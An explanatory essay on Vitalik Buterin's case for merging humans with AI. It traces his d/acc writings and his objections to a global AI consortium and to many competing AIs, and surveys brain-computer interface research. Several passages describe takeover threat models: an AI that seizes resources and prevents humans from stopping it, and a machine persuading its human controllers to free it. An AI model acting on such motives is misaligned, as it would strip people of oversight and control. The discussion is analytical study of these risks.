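# Vitalik Buterin's case for merging humans with AI

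## The problem Buterin wanted to solve

Vitalik Buterin created Ethereum when he was 19. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain without a central owner. It was the second most valuable blockchain in the world when Roberts (2023) wrote about Buterin for *Fortune* in *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now*. By then Buterin was writing about much more than cryptocurrency. In *My techno-optimism*, an essay of about 10,000 words, Buterin (2023) answered a manifesto that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a month earlier.

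Andreessen had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and for markets to build it. Buterin agreed that technology has done enormous good and that even a ten-year delay can do great harm. But he did not think the pursuit of profit alone would steer technology toward goals like protecting the environment. He pointed out that the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed agreements such as the Montreal Protocol, and that solar panels improved because decades of concern about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them.

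Towards the end of the essay, Buterin proposed that people merge with AI, joining their thinking to the machines' so closely that they take part in the decisions. He reached this proposal largely by ruling out the alternatives, so his case depends heavily on his reasons for rejecting them.

### e/acc and d/acc

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, was gaining followers in the autumn of 2023. Its supporters want to speed up technology in general, including AI. Buterin has some sympathy for them. He thinks, for instance, that US regulators are far too slow to approve drugs. But he was uneasy about their enthusiasm for military technology, which seemed to him to require believing that the leading technological power will be on the right side of most conflicts, now and in the future.

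Buterin named his programme d/acc. The "d" can stand for defence, decentralization, democracy or differential, and the aim is to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains break. Fewer people die in a world where defence is easy, and Buterin thinks such a world is also easier to govern freely, citing mountainous Switzerland as an example. Before his essay, effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, had written about favouring some technologies over others as "differential technology development".

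Buterin conceded that none of this settles what to do about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all mental work. Better vaccines and safer software might make the next century more pleasant, but they do not determine who is in charge once such a system exists.

### A new kind of mind

Buterin sees AI as a new type of mind that is improving quickly and has a serious chance of overtaking human faculties altogether. He therefore puts it in a much smaller class than the printing press, the telephone and the aeroplane, the inventions with which people who dismiss worries about AI often group it. He compares its rise to humans surpassing monkeys, multicellular life surpassing single cells, and possibly the Industrial Revolution. He accepts that pessimists about earlier inventions have been wrong on balance, but if he has classified AI correctly, that record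 is poor evidence about what comes next.

One risk Buterin sees in superintelligent AI is human extinction. His argument uses an idea from AI safety research called instrumental convergence. Whatever a superintelligent system's final goal is, getting resources and making sure nobody can stop it will usually help it reach that goal. The Earth is full of resources, and humans are a predictable threat to the system's safety. Developers could try to give it the explicit goal of protecting people, but nobody knows how to do that in a way that would still work in situations they hadn't foreseen.

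Buterin calls this view a speculative hypothesis with many steps, but thinks it deserves at least a little worry because it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the much more confident position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety organisation, that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. Buterin does not need so strong a claim, because he also objects to the futures in which everyone survives.

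### Humans as pets

Buterin asked people to name a depiction, fictional or not, of a world with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in. By far the most common answer was the Culture, the interstellar civilisation in Iain Banks's science fiction novels. Its human citizens live for about 400 years in comfort and good health, on friendly terms with vast AIs called Minds.

Buterin objects that the Minds run everything. Human characters who do something large and serious in the novels are nearly always acting for a Mind. Buterin borrowed part of this criticism from Gavin Leech's essay *Against the Culture*, which notes one exception, Zakalwe, who can do the immoral things the Minds don't want to do. Even the meaningful jobs that humans do get seemed contrived to Buterin. He asked ChatGPT why the Minds wouldn't do those jobs themselves, and found its answers underwhelming. He concluded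 that in a world dominated by friendly superintelligence, it is very hard for humans to be anything other than pets.

That conclusion combines a prediction (humans will have no important part to play) with a judgement (this would be bad), and a reader can accept the first without the second. Leech himself thought that few people have so strong a need to be needed that they would give up the comforts. By late 2026 many people close to AI development believed the prediction and had come to terms with it. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, described an employee of a large AI lab who casually told her that he saw no future for humanity other than rule by a hopefully benevolent AI. She had been in San Francisco for three weeks and had already learned that many people there count this among the better outcomes. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, objected to the same attitude.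 One of his examples was the blogger Scott Alexander, who had written that if an AI of godlike intelligence and benevolence existed, people should just ask it to arrange the universe as it saw fit.

The position is now called handoverism. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it as the belief that humanity should hand control to an all-powerful AI, and cites a single writer's estimate, by Teslo, that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports it. Williams adds that the general public intensely dislikes the idea, and that Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, had just denied that he or his company favours it. So most people probably agree with Buterin's judgement about pets, though he offers little to persuade someone who would be content in the Culture.

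Nielsen (2023) criticised the prediction in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, a reply published two days after the essay, remarking that forces much larger than any individual already dominate people's lives. An employee of a big organisation often acts for a system that no one person controls. Buterin partly answers this elsewhere in the essay, where he discusses the human in the loop, a person whose input or approval a process needs while it is running. He writes that such people have prevented nuclear wars and allowed the opening of the Berlin Wall. Organisations consist of people who can refuse, and if machines take over the work, that check disappears. This would be a greater loss of control than office workers already accept.

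### Why people could not simply stay in command

Much science fiction avoids the problem by having superintelligent machines take orders from ordinary humans, as the ship's computer does in Star Trek. Buterin finds this arrangement wildly unstable. He can imagine it only as a transitional stage, lasting perhaps a decade before computers control starships entirely and the ships no longer need large hallways, artificial gravity or climate control.

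The first of his two reasons is competition. A human commander would be far less intelligent than the machine and have less information, so waiting for the human would make each decision slower or worse. Where civilisations compete to any degree, those that give humans a smaller role will outperform those that insist on human control. This would happen even if nobody wanted it, provided that human control is a disadvantage and rivals are free to give it up.

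The other reason is that the machine might persuade people to free it. Buterin asks readers to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child, and whether, given enough time to talk, they could get the child to sign a paper setting them free. He says he has not run the experiment, but his instinct is a strong yes. The comparison assumes that the machine wants to be free, since otherwise it would have no reason to argue for its freedom. The competition argument does not need this assumption, so Buterin's case depends mostly on that argument.

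Nielsen thought the competition argument plausible but too broad, citing chess as a counterexample. Chess is fiercely competitive and computers play it far better than people, yet humans still run the game and hold the world championship. The example works because championship chess bans engines and the players accept officials who enforce the ban. No such official stops a company or an army from handing its planning to an AI. Chess therefore narrows Buterin's premise to contests in which nobody can enforce a ban on the stronger player, which include most of the ones he worries about. The premise may also cause trouble for merged humans.

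### A single global AI body

If unregulated competition pushes humans out, one remedy is to end the competition. Buterin describes this as the default plan among people who worry about AI. A near-term version is a proposed "multinational AGI consortium", or MAGIC. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever a person can. If the consortium built superintelligence, it would have a natural path to becoming a minimal world government. A longer-term version is the "pivotal act", in which an AI takes a one-time action that makes defence easier and leaves humans in charge.

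Buterin's main practical objection is that people do not trust anyone with that much power. As evidence, he ran polls on three social media platforms, asking respondents to choose between a monopoly on advanced AI for one group with a ten-year head start and a ten-year delay for everyone. The group was a corporation, a government or a multinational body. A majority preferred the delay in all nine cases, by at least two to one in seven of them.

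Buterin acknowledges that the polls were small, but he thought their uniform results made up for that. Uniformity doesn't help if the same kind of person answered every poll. Nielsen noted that Buterin's followers tend to be interested in decentralized alternatives to state currencies, so they would probably dislike a central authority. The results are therefore weak evidence about the public. They also measure distrust of a monopoly, not whether a well-designed body would govern badly.

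Buterin makes a better argument earlier in the essay, where he discusses the Chinese proverb "the sky is high and the emperor is far away." Even harsh empires left people some practical freedom, because a ruler's attention is limited and he has to work through local agents. AI could remove both limits. Buterin noted that OpenAI was serving more than a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and feared that similar tools would let a political elite of 500, or a board of five, keep control of a whole country. With robot soldiers, nobody could refuse an order, and with good enough surveillance, the opposition would have nowhere to regroup. A regime like that might last indefinitely. OpenAI itself provided a small example of opaque authority the week he published. Its board had just tried to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, without explaining why, and backed down when staff threatened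 to leave en masse.

He has kept to this view. In 2026 Alexander defended "plan C", in which AI companies that care about safety race ahead of the rest and pause when their systems are about to become dangerous. They then spend their lead on making one AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that despite its good intentions, the plan works out much the same as openly domineering plans to win the race. He judges a strategy by whether the world would be better if everyone followed it, and plan C does badly by that standard. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he argued that if several labs adopted it, each would start to treat the others' progress as a threat, even though all claimed to be protecting the public. This objection is stronger than the polls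 because it does not rely on what his followers think, though he claims only medium confidence in it.

### Many competing AIs

Opponents of a global body usually prefer what Buterin calls polytheistic AI, in which many people and companies develop many AIs so that none grows far more powerful than the others. Buterin's experience with Ethereum, the decentralized network he co-founded, made him doubt this plan.

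Computers take part in Ethereum by running a program called a client, and several independent teams write clients. The community does not want any one client to run more than half of the network, because a fault in it would then affect most participants at once. One client, Prysm, had a share above 70%, which fell below 45% only because people in the community noticed the problem and worked on it. They have had to make similar efforts against geographic concentration and the dominance of large staking pools, which combine many holders' coins to help run the network. Buterin concludes that balance takes deliberate effort to maintain, and adds that many ordinary markets have turned out to be natural monopolies.

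The Prysm effort worked, which could encourage a polytheist, but Buterin argues that superintelligence may leave no chance for a similar effort. An AI that can improve its own design becomes better at improving it, so the strongest system could pull away from the others very quickly. Ethereum's users could restore the balance by switching to another client, but he argues that once AIs are more powerful than humans, no remaining force could do so. Nielsen, who disputes much else in the essay, agreed with him on this point, arguing that information economies very often end with one winner taking most of the market. The argument depends on speed. If self-improvement were slow, or if rivals could copy each advance within months, the leader might never get out of reach.

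Buterin seems to have warmed somewhat to having many developers since then. EconoTimes reports his sympathy for labs that publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that others can run them, because wider access could leave countries less dependent on a few firms. This is in slight tension with his 2023 view that a balance among superintelligent AIs would not hold. Wider access also does not resolve his second objection to polytheism, that even if the balance held, it would be a balance among AIs, with humans as their pets.

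### The gap

Another option is not to build superintelligence at all. Respondents to Buterin's own polls tended to favour delay, and he wondered whether a ban on extremely advanced AI research, perhaps with an exception for medicine, might be more popular than licensing schemes that favour a few companies. He did not expect a ban to hold permanently. Unless a world government can find and stop every small group experimenting on its own graphics chips, he wrote, someone will eventually create a superintelligence, which might think a thousand times faster than people do. He did not say how long that might take, and a fifty-year ban would be worth a lot even if it eventually failed.

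Three years later, others faced much the same problem. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Being Against Handoverism* that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative he knew of to letting AIs take charge was either worse or too unstable to last. He added that it would be really good if someone came up with a better plan.

Buterin's plan is to enhance the human mind, which the other plans leave alone. If the problem with human commanders is that they are slow and poorly informed, one can try to make them faster and better informed, first with software and later, perhaps, with implants and uploaded minds. To fill the gap, this would have to work for a great many people, or it would only produce another small group with too much power.

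## The proposal, from editing tools to uploaded minds

In a section of his essay headed "A happy path: merge with the AIs?", Buterin described an idea he had recently heard about. Under this proposal, developers would work less on AI as something separate from people and more on tools that improve human thinking.

### Revising a draft together

With the best-known image generators of 2023, a person typed a description and the AI did everything else. Buterin wanted more tools like the generative fill in Adobe's Photoshop, which uses AI to add or replace parts of a picture. The artist or the AI makes an early draft, which they then improve together with real-time feedback. The AI does most of the drawing, while the artist keeps deciding what should change. Buterin had tried generative fill and found that it took some getting used to but worked quite well.

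The person is useful here because a short prompt leaves out much of what they want. In February 2024 Buterin told the podcast host Sina (2024), in *Vitalik Buterin on making sense in a changing world*, that one prompt was generally enough to dazzle people, but a picture for a particular purpose took about ten rounds. He might tell the AI to redo a corner, make the cat 50% larger or give it four legs instead of five. AI also made him about five times better at creating browser extensions, but his own share of the work was shrinking towards checking and correcting, with debugging taking up around 95% of his programming time, up from 80%.

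Buterin's other example, the Open Agency Architecture, splits an AI "mind" into separate components that interpret information, make plans and carry them out, with a range of people giving feedback between them. If such a system managed a city's water supply, one component might report a falling reservoir, another might propose which districts to cut off, and another might close the valves. Engineers could correct the report before the planner used it, and residents could reject the plan before any valve closed. People would have a better chance of catching a mistake or a bad goal before it caused harm. But every check takes time, which is the weakness Buterin saw in human command.

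Buterin expected almost everyone to welcome tools like these. He thought that even Daron Acemoglu, an economist whose work is far from AI futurism, seemed to want much the same thing in *Power and Progress*.

### Why tools are not enough

Buterin goes further because he thinks no group of humans "using tools with their hands" could compete with the superintelligence he expects someone to build eventually. If a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than people waited ten seconds for someone to type a correction, it would lose nearly three hours' worth of human thinking.

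This is Buterin's competition argument again, applied to his own editing tools. Removing the human helps most in contests that move at computer speed, so his premise is strongest there and weaker where physical processes set the pace. In a cyberattack that unfolds within seconds, waiting for a human could decide the outcome. A drug trial takes months however fast the researchers think, so a ten-second human decision adds almost no delay.

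He also thought there was probably time to prepare. He told Sina that his median date for the singularity, when AI would surpass people at everything, was around 2060, with a 95% confidence interval from 2030 to 2200. The later steps of his plan need far better neuroscience, so the plan makes more sense if the singularity is decades away than if it is a few years away.

### Brain-computer interfaces

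If hands are too slow, the next step is to connect the brain directly to the computer. The person would think of a question or an aim, and the machine would gather facts, make suggestions or carry out a plan. Buterin expected brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) to cut the time for each exchange between person and machine from seconds to milliseconds, and to make getting a computer's help take much less mental effort. A thousandfold cut in delay would offset a thousandfold difference in thinking speed only if the brain could form judgements as quickly as the device could transmit them.

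Talking to Sina, Buterin placed brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) on a spectrum by how tight the feedback is between brain and computer. Programs such as AutoGPT, an early AI agent that could work on a goal for hours by itself, are at the loose end. A chatbot that answers after 30 seconds is tighter, and an AI photo editor can respond within hundreds of milliseconds. He also includes eye tracking, because people move their eyes much less consciously than their hands. Devices that read neurons from outside the skull are tighter still, and implants are the most powerful. Ideally, he said, multiplying eight-digit numbers or looking up a population figure would feel as easy as remembering which country you come from.

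This scale measures only delay, and on it merging looks like a gradual continuation of ordinary software improvement. Control also depends on who sets the options. For example, a video game responds within milliseconds but gives the player no say over its rules.

### Better brains and uploaded minds

Buterin admits that the later stages of the path "get weird". He says only that advances in biology offer various ways to improve the brain directly, without specifying which ones or how much they might achieve. Biological enhancement would let a person think better with no machine involved. It would address the limits of the brain itself, which a faster connection cannot do.

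Uploading combines the biological and computing paths. The mind would run on a computer, so the slower speed of a biological brain would no longer delay the machine. Of the four steps, only uploading could plausibly close a thousandfold gap in speed, because it replaces neurons with hardware.

But the benefit Buterin stresses is physical safety. People would no longer have to protect "squishy" bodies and could make backups instead. He told Sina that a mind could stream a live copy of itself and restart elsewhere if a bomb destroyed its server. He considered this a massive win by itself because people justify so many horrible things in the name of safety. His argument assumes that the restarted copy would be the same person rather than a new one with the same memories, which philosophers dispute.

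Uploads could also explore the stars. Breakthrough Starshot is a plan to use a laser to push a probe to Alpha Centauri, about four light years away. The acceleration, about 10,000 times Earth's gravity, would crush a human body, but a robot could survive it. Buterin sees the BCI industry partly as a way to build the neuroscience expertise that such a future would need.

Buterin's final goal is to keep superintelligent AI from massively outcompeting people. He prefers a universe of minds that remember being human but think a million times faster than today's humans to a universe of robots with no consciousness, and he thought pretty much any philosophy would support this preference. The choice is easy because it leaves out conscious AIs. In the same interview, Buterin said that an AI that talks about inner experience might just be imitating the human writing in its training data, so we couldn't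 tell from its words whether it had any. If AIs can have lives worth living, he needs another reason to prefer a universe of former humans.

### Something to build

Buterin also had a strategic reason for the proposal: it gives developers something to do. He observed that the AI safety movement mainly tells them to stop. They can work on alignment, which means getting AI to act on human values, but he thought this lacked economic incentives. Supporters of e/acc tell developers that they are already heroes. Buterin wanted to tell them to build profitable things, but to choose ones that help people thrive. He thought the public might also accept this approach more readily than a call to "pause AI" with no alternative.

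This is a good reason for developers to work on editing tools, which a company can sell soon, but a much weaker reason to work on uploading, which nobody can build yet. A company that sells collaborative tools also does not stop its rivals from selling autonomous ones. In his March talk *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) conceded that AI that adapts to different people and communities is harder to scale, if scaling means reaching $10 trillion within two years. Investors who want that kind of growth will therefore tend to favour automation unless customers or laws make other approaches more profitable.

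### Mecha suits and shorter timelines

Buterin (2025) reduced the path to three stages in *d/acc*, a sequel to the 2023 essay. For now, developers should build AI as tools instead of highly autonomous agents. Virtual reality, BCIs and myoelectrics, which pick up electrical signals from muscles, would then tighten the feedback between people and AI. Eventually, the superintelligence would be a close combination of machines and people. Biological enhancement and uploading are missing from this list, though the last stage could include both.

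Buterin felt that his plan for superintelligence had seemed disconnected from the rest of d/acc, so he looked for links. A BCI could connect people through a computer and let them communicate their thoughts and intentions in more detail. Cheap imaging tools like those the company Openwater is building could help treat disease and also serve BCIs. Devcon, an Ethereum conference, had already held a "d/acc Discovery Day" in autumn 2024 with speakers on neurotechnology, biology, and physical, cyber and information defence. By Buterin's account, people there enjoyed learning about very different kinds of work. The leading BCI projects were still proprietary, and he wanted better ways to fund open ones.

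He also answered the criticism he found most compelling, which came from some people in AI safety who expected AGI within three years and superintelligence three years after that. They argued that on that schedule, speeding up good technologies is not enough, and governments also have to slow down dangerous ones.

His preferred measure was legal liability, especially for users. People who had to pay for the harm their AI did would want systems that responded regularly to their intentions, which would give developers a reason to build them. Liability would therefore supply some of the incentive missing from his 2023 argument about profitable products.

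If liability was not enough, he favoured having a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for one or two years. Industrial AI chips could stop running unless three major international bodies signed an approval every week. Buterin called both liability and the computing cut temporary stopgaps, because in five years a laptop will probably be able to do what takes a supercomputer today. He then discussed defences against hacking, engineered plagues and manipulation as a more stable answer. In 2023 he had recommended merging partly because it would be easier to sell than a pause, but he was now designing a pause and mostly wanted to use the time to build defences.

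In a post on X on January 10, 2025, reproduced by BlockTempo (2025), Buterin wrote that "AI done right is mecha suits for the human mind." A mecha is a large robot that a pilot steers from inside. AI done wrong, he warned, creates independent intelligent life that can copy itself, which could permanently disempower humans. When someone asked about AI agents, he replied that the word sometimes means AI that makes complex plans and runs for days without human involvement, but more often means something much more modest. According to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin warns we need decentralized defenses to handle AI risks*, he considered chatbots that improve user interfaces beneficial but worried about agents that run for long periods. The mecha metaphor does not require an implant. Since a pilot can climb out of a mecha, the metaphor fits a good editing tool at least as well as it fits merging.

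By August he was complaining that developers were trying to make AI as "agentic" as possible. In a post that Coinspeaker (2025) reproduced, he argued that more ways for people to give input would make AI both safer and better at its work. He expected the advantage in quality to last "for quite a while", which suggests it could end. MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration* quotes him as preferring open-weights models with good editing functions to models that only create from scratch. He also wished for a BCI that would show him a work as the AI generated it, detect how he felt about each part and adjust accordingly.

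The person has a smaller role in this BCI than in the 2023 version, which would have let people access more computing power and use it for their own plans. In this one, the person watches and reacts while the AI works out what to change. That could make a very good editing tool, but it would not make anyone think faster.

### An option for those who want to keep up

ForkLog's *Buterin Envisions Future Alliance Between AI and Ethereum* (2026) covers a post of February 9 in which Buterin placed uploading and merging in the long term. They were for people who want to keep up with AIs that think millions of times faster than humans. He gave more attention to four nearer projects:

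- tools for using AI privately
- payments and deposits on Ethereum for AI programs that deal with each other
- AI models on people's own computers that check software and transactions for them
- markets and voting systems that use AI to get around the limits of human attention

Making merging optional is hard to reconcile with Buterin's 2023 warning that people would become pets. If he still believes that, anyone who declines to merge is accepting life as a pet. Otherwise, something else has to protect the influence of people who don't merge, most obviously the tools and defences he was now promoting.

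He remained as hostile as ever to AI that acts independently. Ten days later he responded to a developer known as Sigil, who had described an AI agent that earns money, improves itself and copies itself. According to ForkLog (2026), he replied that such agents now produce "slop" instead of solving useful problems, and that more powerful ones would raise the risk of an irreversible outcome harmful to humanity.

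In his March talk, Buterin compared the AI he wanted to a bicycle for the mind, as opposed to a car in which the passenger falls asleep. He asked for software that lets people keep requesting changes while the AI works, and for careful limits on what an agent may do without human confirmation. He also suggested a private AI "shadow" of a person, which could read an organisation's secrets and output a single decision without leaking anything else. This would let large groups decide confidential matters. But the person would take no part while the shadow was deciding, so the idea is closer to delegation than to merging. He did not mention BCIs or uploading.

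In the May interview *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era*, Buterin, Dew and Pande (2026) discussed the risks of relying too much on automated systems. They also considered why learning and thinking for yourself, which strengthen the mind without new technology, might matter more as AI improves.

The "SURA" in the title of the November essay *Contra Scott on SURA* stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". It proposes that employees who think their AI company is recklessly building something that could end the world should resign and explain their concerns to the media and governments. According to EconoTimes, Buterin presented this as one option, alongside moving to work that is entirely for social benefit. In 2023 he had worried that "just stop" left developers with nothing to do, but he now accepted it as reasonable advice for those who believe their own work is too dangerous.

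His proposals in the November essay were mostly about sharing power over AI. He wanted to distribute defensive AI tools so that no organisation would have a decisive advantage. He also suggested a "transparent sandbox" that would physically split a model's weights between jurisdictions, so that no single organisation could easily control them all. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) adds cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. None of the six parts Buterin outlined at the start of the essay is about merging.

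### From main answer to distant option

Buterin has kept the steps in the same order since 2023, with editing tools first and uploading last. But in 2023 he called something like merging the most natural option for a future that is both superintelligent and human. By February 2026 he was describing it as a long-term possibility for those who wanted it, and in November he centred his answer on shared defences and wider access to AI. This is good evidence that his emphasis changed, but much weaker evidence that he changed his mind, because a post about Ethereum, a talk about civic technology and a dispute over AI labs' strategy all gave him less reason to discuss uploading than the 2023 essay about the long-term future did.

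Shorter timelines probably explain part of the shift. In early 2024 Buterin put the singularity at around 2060. In the November essay he contrasted the chatbots of 2024 with AI that was proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026, and he took seriously the view that an AI powerful enough to destroy the world might be less than three years away. A plan that depends on widespread brain implants, let alone uploads, would be of little use on that timeline.

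Buterin originally argued for merging as a way for people to keep up with a superintelligence, and the newer proposals do not provide another. Better tools and defences could protect people for a while and give them more time to decide what to do. If his 2023 premises are right, people will still need something like merging afterwards.

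## What brain-computer interfaces can carry, and whether speed is enough

Buterin expects BCIs to cut each exchange between a person and a machine to milliseconds. This would help people keep up with a superintelligence only if the exchange is what slows them down. Implants now work well enough to provide some evidence on this, but the best results come from restoring ordinary abilities to people who had lost the ability to speak or move, which is different from taking a healthy person beyond those abilities.

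### Reading from the brain

A BCI that reads the brain has sensors and a decoder. The sensors pick up the activity of neurons from outside the skull, from the brain's surface or from inside the tissue. The decoder is a program trained on recordings of the person's brain activity as they try to say known words or make known movements. It learns which patterns go with which words or movements, and can then turn new activity into text, synthetic speech or cursor movement.

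*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent results, which come from one man. He was 45, and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles, had left him paralysed and barely able to speak clearly. Four arrays of 64 electrodes record from the part of his brain that controls speech. While he tries to talk, a neural network estimates every 80 milliseconds which English speech sound he is attempting. A language model then picks the most likely words from a vocabulary of more than 125,000. The words appear on a screen one by one, and the computer can read each finished sentence aloud in an imitation of his voice before the illness.

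Over nearly two years he ran the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, including idle time, and kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 words per minute. By his own strict rating, 53% of the sentences were exactly right at once and another 26% mostly right. He corrected 13% himself, and about 8% were wrong. In tests where he repeated sentences from a screen, the decoder got over 99% of words right at 31 words per minute when he voiced them, and 96.5% at 50 words per minute when he mouthed them.

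*Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* (2025) gives typical speeds of 36 words per minute for typing on a smartphone and 160 for conversation, and The New York Times (2024) gives 51 for average typing. The man writes about as fast as an ordinary typist and talks at about a third of the normal speed. This is a large improvement for someone with his illness, but a healthy person would not communicate faster with his implant.

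Accuracy has improved much more than speed in recent years. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (2026) covers a 2021 implant that managed 15 words per minute from a vocabulary of only 50 words. By 2023, two implants, each tested in a single participant, had reached 62 and 78 words per minute, but both got roughly a quarter of the words wrong with a large vocabulary. Card and colleagues' implant makes far fewer errors at a slightly lower speed.

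Companies are now running speech trials too. In September 2026 Paradromics announced that its first participant had chosen her own words and talked to her grandchildren on the phone through its implant. A week later, *ALS Patient Speaks Again After Neuralink Turns His Thoughts Into Spoken Words* (Quintet, 2026) described the third participant in a similar trial by Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company.

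Cursor control through a brain-computer interface is also still worse than with a mouse. Researchers measure it in bits per second, where one bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, and the score rises with both speed and precision. Card and colleagues' participant reached 2.9 bits per second by imagining hand movements. In *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse*, people using a normal mouse scored between 4.8 and 5.4 in a two-dimensional task. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough.

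Buterin's claim about milliseconds conflates delay, which is how long a signal takes to get through, with throughput, which is how much gets through per second. In these results, the decoder's 80-millisecond steps are already short, but at 56 words per minute a new word arrives only about once a second.

### Writing to the brain

Merging would also need a fast route from the computer to the brain. Speech implants do not offer one because, according to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, they send no feedback to the user by stimulation. The participant in Card and colleagues' study checks the computer's output on a screen.

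Other devices write to the brain with electrical pulses that change the activity of neurons. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (Jiang, 2026) cites stimulators that respond to brain activity in epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, and a 2021 experiment in which artificial touch sensations helped a person control a robotic arm. These devices correct a faulty rhythm or produce a simple sensation. None of them delivers a fact or an argument to the brain, which Buterin's plan would require.

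Jiang doubts that stimulation could install a physical skill all at once. A pianist's brain activity fits that pianist's hands, muscles and years of corrected mistakes, so copying the pattern into someone else's cortex would not make them a pianist. Stimulation might still speed up learning by improving feedback. Jiang leaves open whether a device could write abstract knowledge directly into the brain, which matters more for merging with AI than whether it could install physical skills.

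### A case of exceeding normal ability

A brain implant user has already outperformed able-bodied people in one narrow respect, reaction time. *Control of a commercially available vehicle by a tetraplegic human* (2025) compared a paralysed implant user with 20 able-bodied people on two reaction-time tests, one of them a braking task. The implant user clicked by brain signal and the others with a finger. The implant user was faster on average in both tests, probably because the signal did not have to travel down the arm and move a muscle.

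The advantage is a shorter delay. The only decision was whether to click, which carries at most one bit of information, so the result is relevant to emergency braking but is little evidence of whether an implant would help someone judge a complicated plan.

### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) argue that throughput has a low limit that no implant will raise. They reviewed measurements of human performance spanning most of a century. For each task, they worked out how many different actions a person could have taken in the time available and converted that number into bits. They ignored variations that don't affect the result, such as how hard a typist hits a key.

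An advanced typist copying a manuscript produces 120 words per minute, or two per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives:

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

At that rate a person picks one of about 1,000 possible actions every second. To check whether slow fingers hold the typist back, Zheng and Meister separated perception from movement by looking at blindfolded Rubik's cube solving, where competitors first study the cube and then solve it without seeing it. A record holder took in the cube's arrangement, or 65 bits, in about 5.5 seconds, which is 11.8 bits per second before any solving moves. In The Transmitter's interview *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister said that this kind of match between perception and movement shows that fingers and voice are not a tight bottleneck.

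Some of the other rates in their review are higher, though all are tiny by a computer's standards:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Playing the video game StarCraft professionally | 10 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking (17 languages) | 39 |

The figure for speech depends on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) gives about 39 bits per second for the sounds of speech but only about 13 for the words. The figure for words is close to Zheng and Meister's estimate. By the method they used for the typist, Card and colleagues' participant communicates at about 4.7 bits per second. Implants therefore have room to improve,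 but reaching the speed of conversation would only about triple his rate.

Musk founded Neuralink partly because he thinks fingers are too slow for people to live in symbiosis with AI. Zheng and Meister predict that his brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second no matter how many electrodes connected them, so he could use a telephone instead. They think people feel they have much more to express than that because they could have any of about 1,000 thoughts in the next second, and mistake this for having them all at once.

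Zheng and Meister take the same view of many medical implants. An early generation of retinal implants tried to send raw images into the visual system, but its users remained legally blind. Since a person extracts only a few bits per second from a scene, they propose having a computer describe the important parts aloud, which requires no surgery.

### Replies to the estimate

The main published reply is that the figure leaves out most of what the brain does. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (2026), the neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought, but not for the unconscious control of movement. Walking or recovering from a stumble uses far more information than choosing to walk, and they say this control engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system.

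Zheng and Meister had considered a related objection, that the brain learns a great deal from images it never consciously registers. They answered with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted, but learning that edges now came in a 40-degree range of angles instead of 180 amounts to only about two bits. This is a reasonable answer about learning from images, but it doesn't cover moment-to-moment control of the body.

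Paradromics, which promotes high-capacity implants, calculated that a body's posture carries about 465 bits per second, based on 14 groups of joints with ten positions each, updated ten times a second. The calculation assumes that every joint moves independently and unpredictably. Real joints move together, and their next position is usually easy to guess, so the true rate is lower.

Both replies suggest that a good implant could control an artificial body in much more detail than 10 bits per second would allow. They give little support to Buterin's case, which concerns whether people can take part in decisions. Sauerbrei himself told The New York Times that he found the argument for the 10-bit limit convincing for conscious tasks.

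Jiang notes that every measurement in the review comes from people using their natural bodies, so the data cannot rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain that an implant might tap. But he gives two reasons to doubt that this would be much faster. First, brain volume varies several thousandfold among mammals, yet the brain's rhythms have stayed at similar frequencies, possibly because they have to match the speed of muscles. Second, an implant that reads more of the brain will also pick up words the person is considering, suppressing or merely reading, and the person will need time to confirm which words they mean. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador said in Scientific American that neural engineering may never get around the limit.

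Even if the true ceiling for deliberate thought were 100 bits per second, a perfect implant might make people only ten times faster, while Buterin imagines machines that think a thousand or even a million times faster.

### What an implant does to the joint speed

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a person spends two seconds thinking about each decision and five seconds reading and typing. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster needs 0.002 seconds. If both take part in every decision, each decision takes 7.002 seconds.

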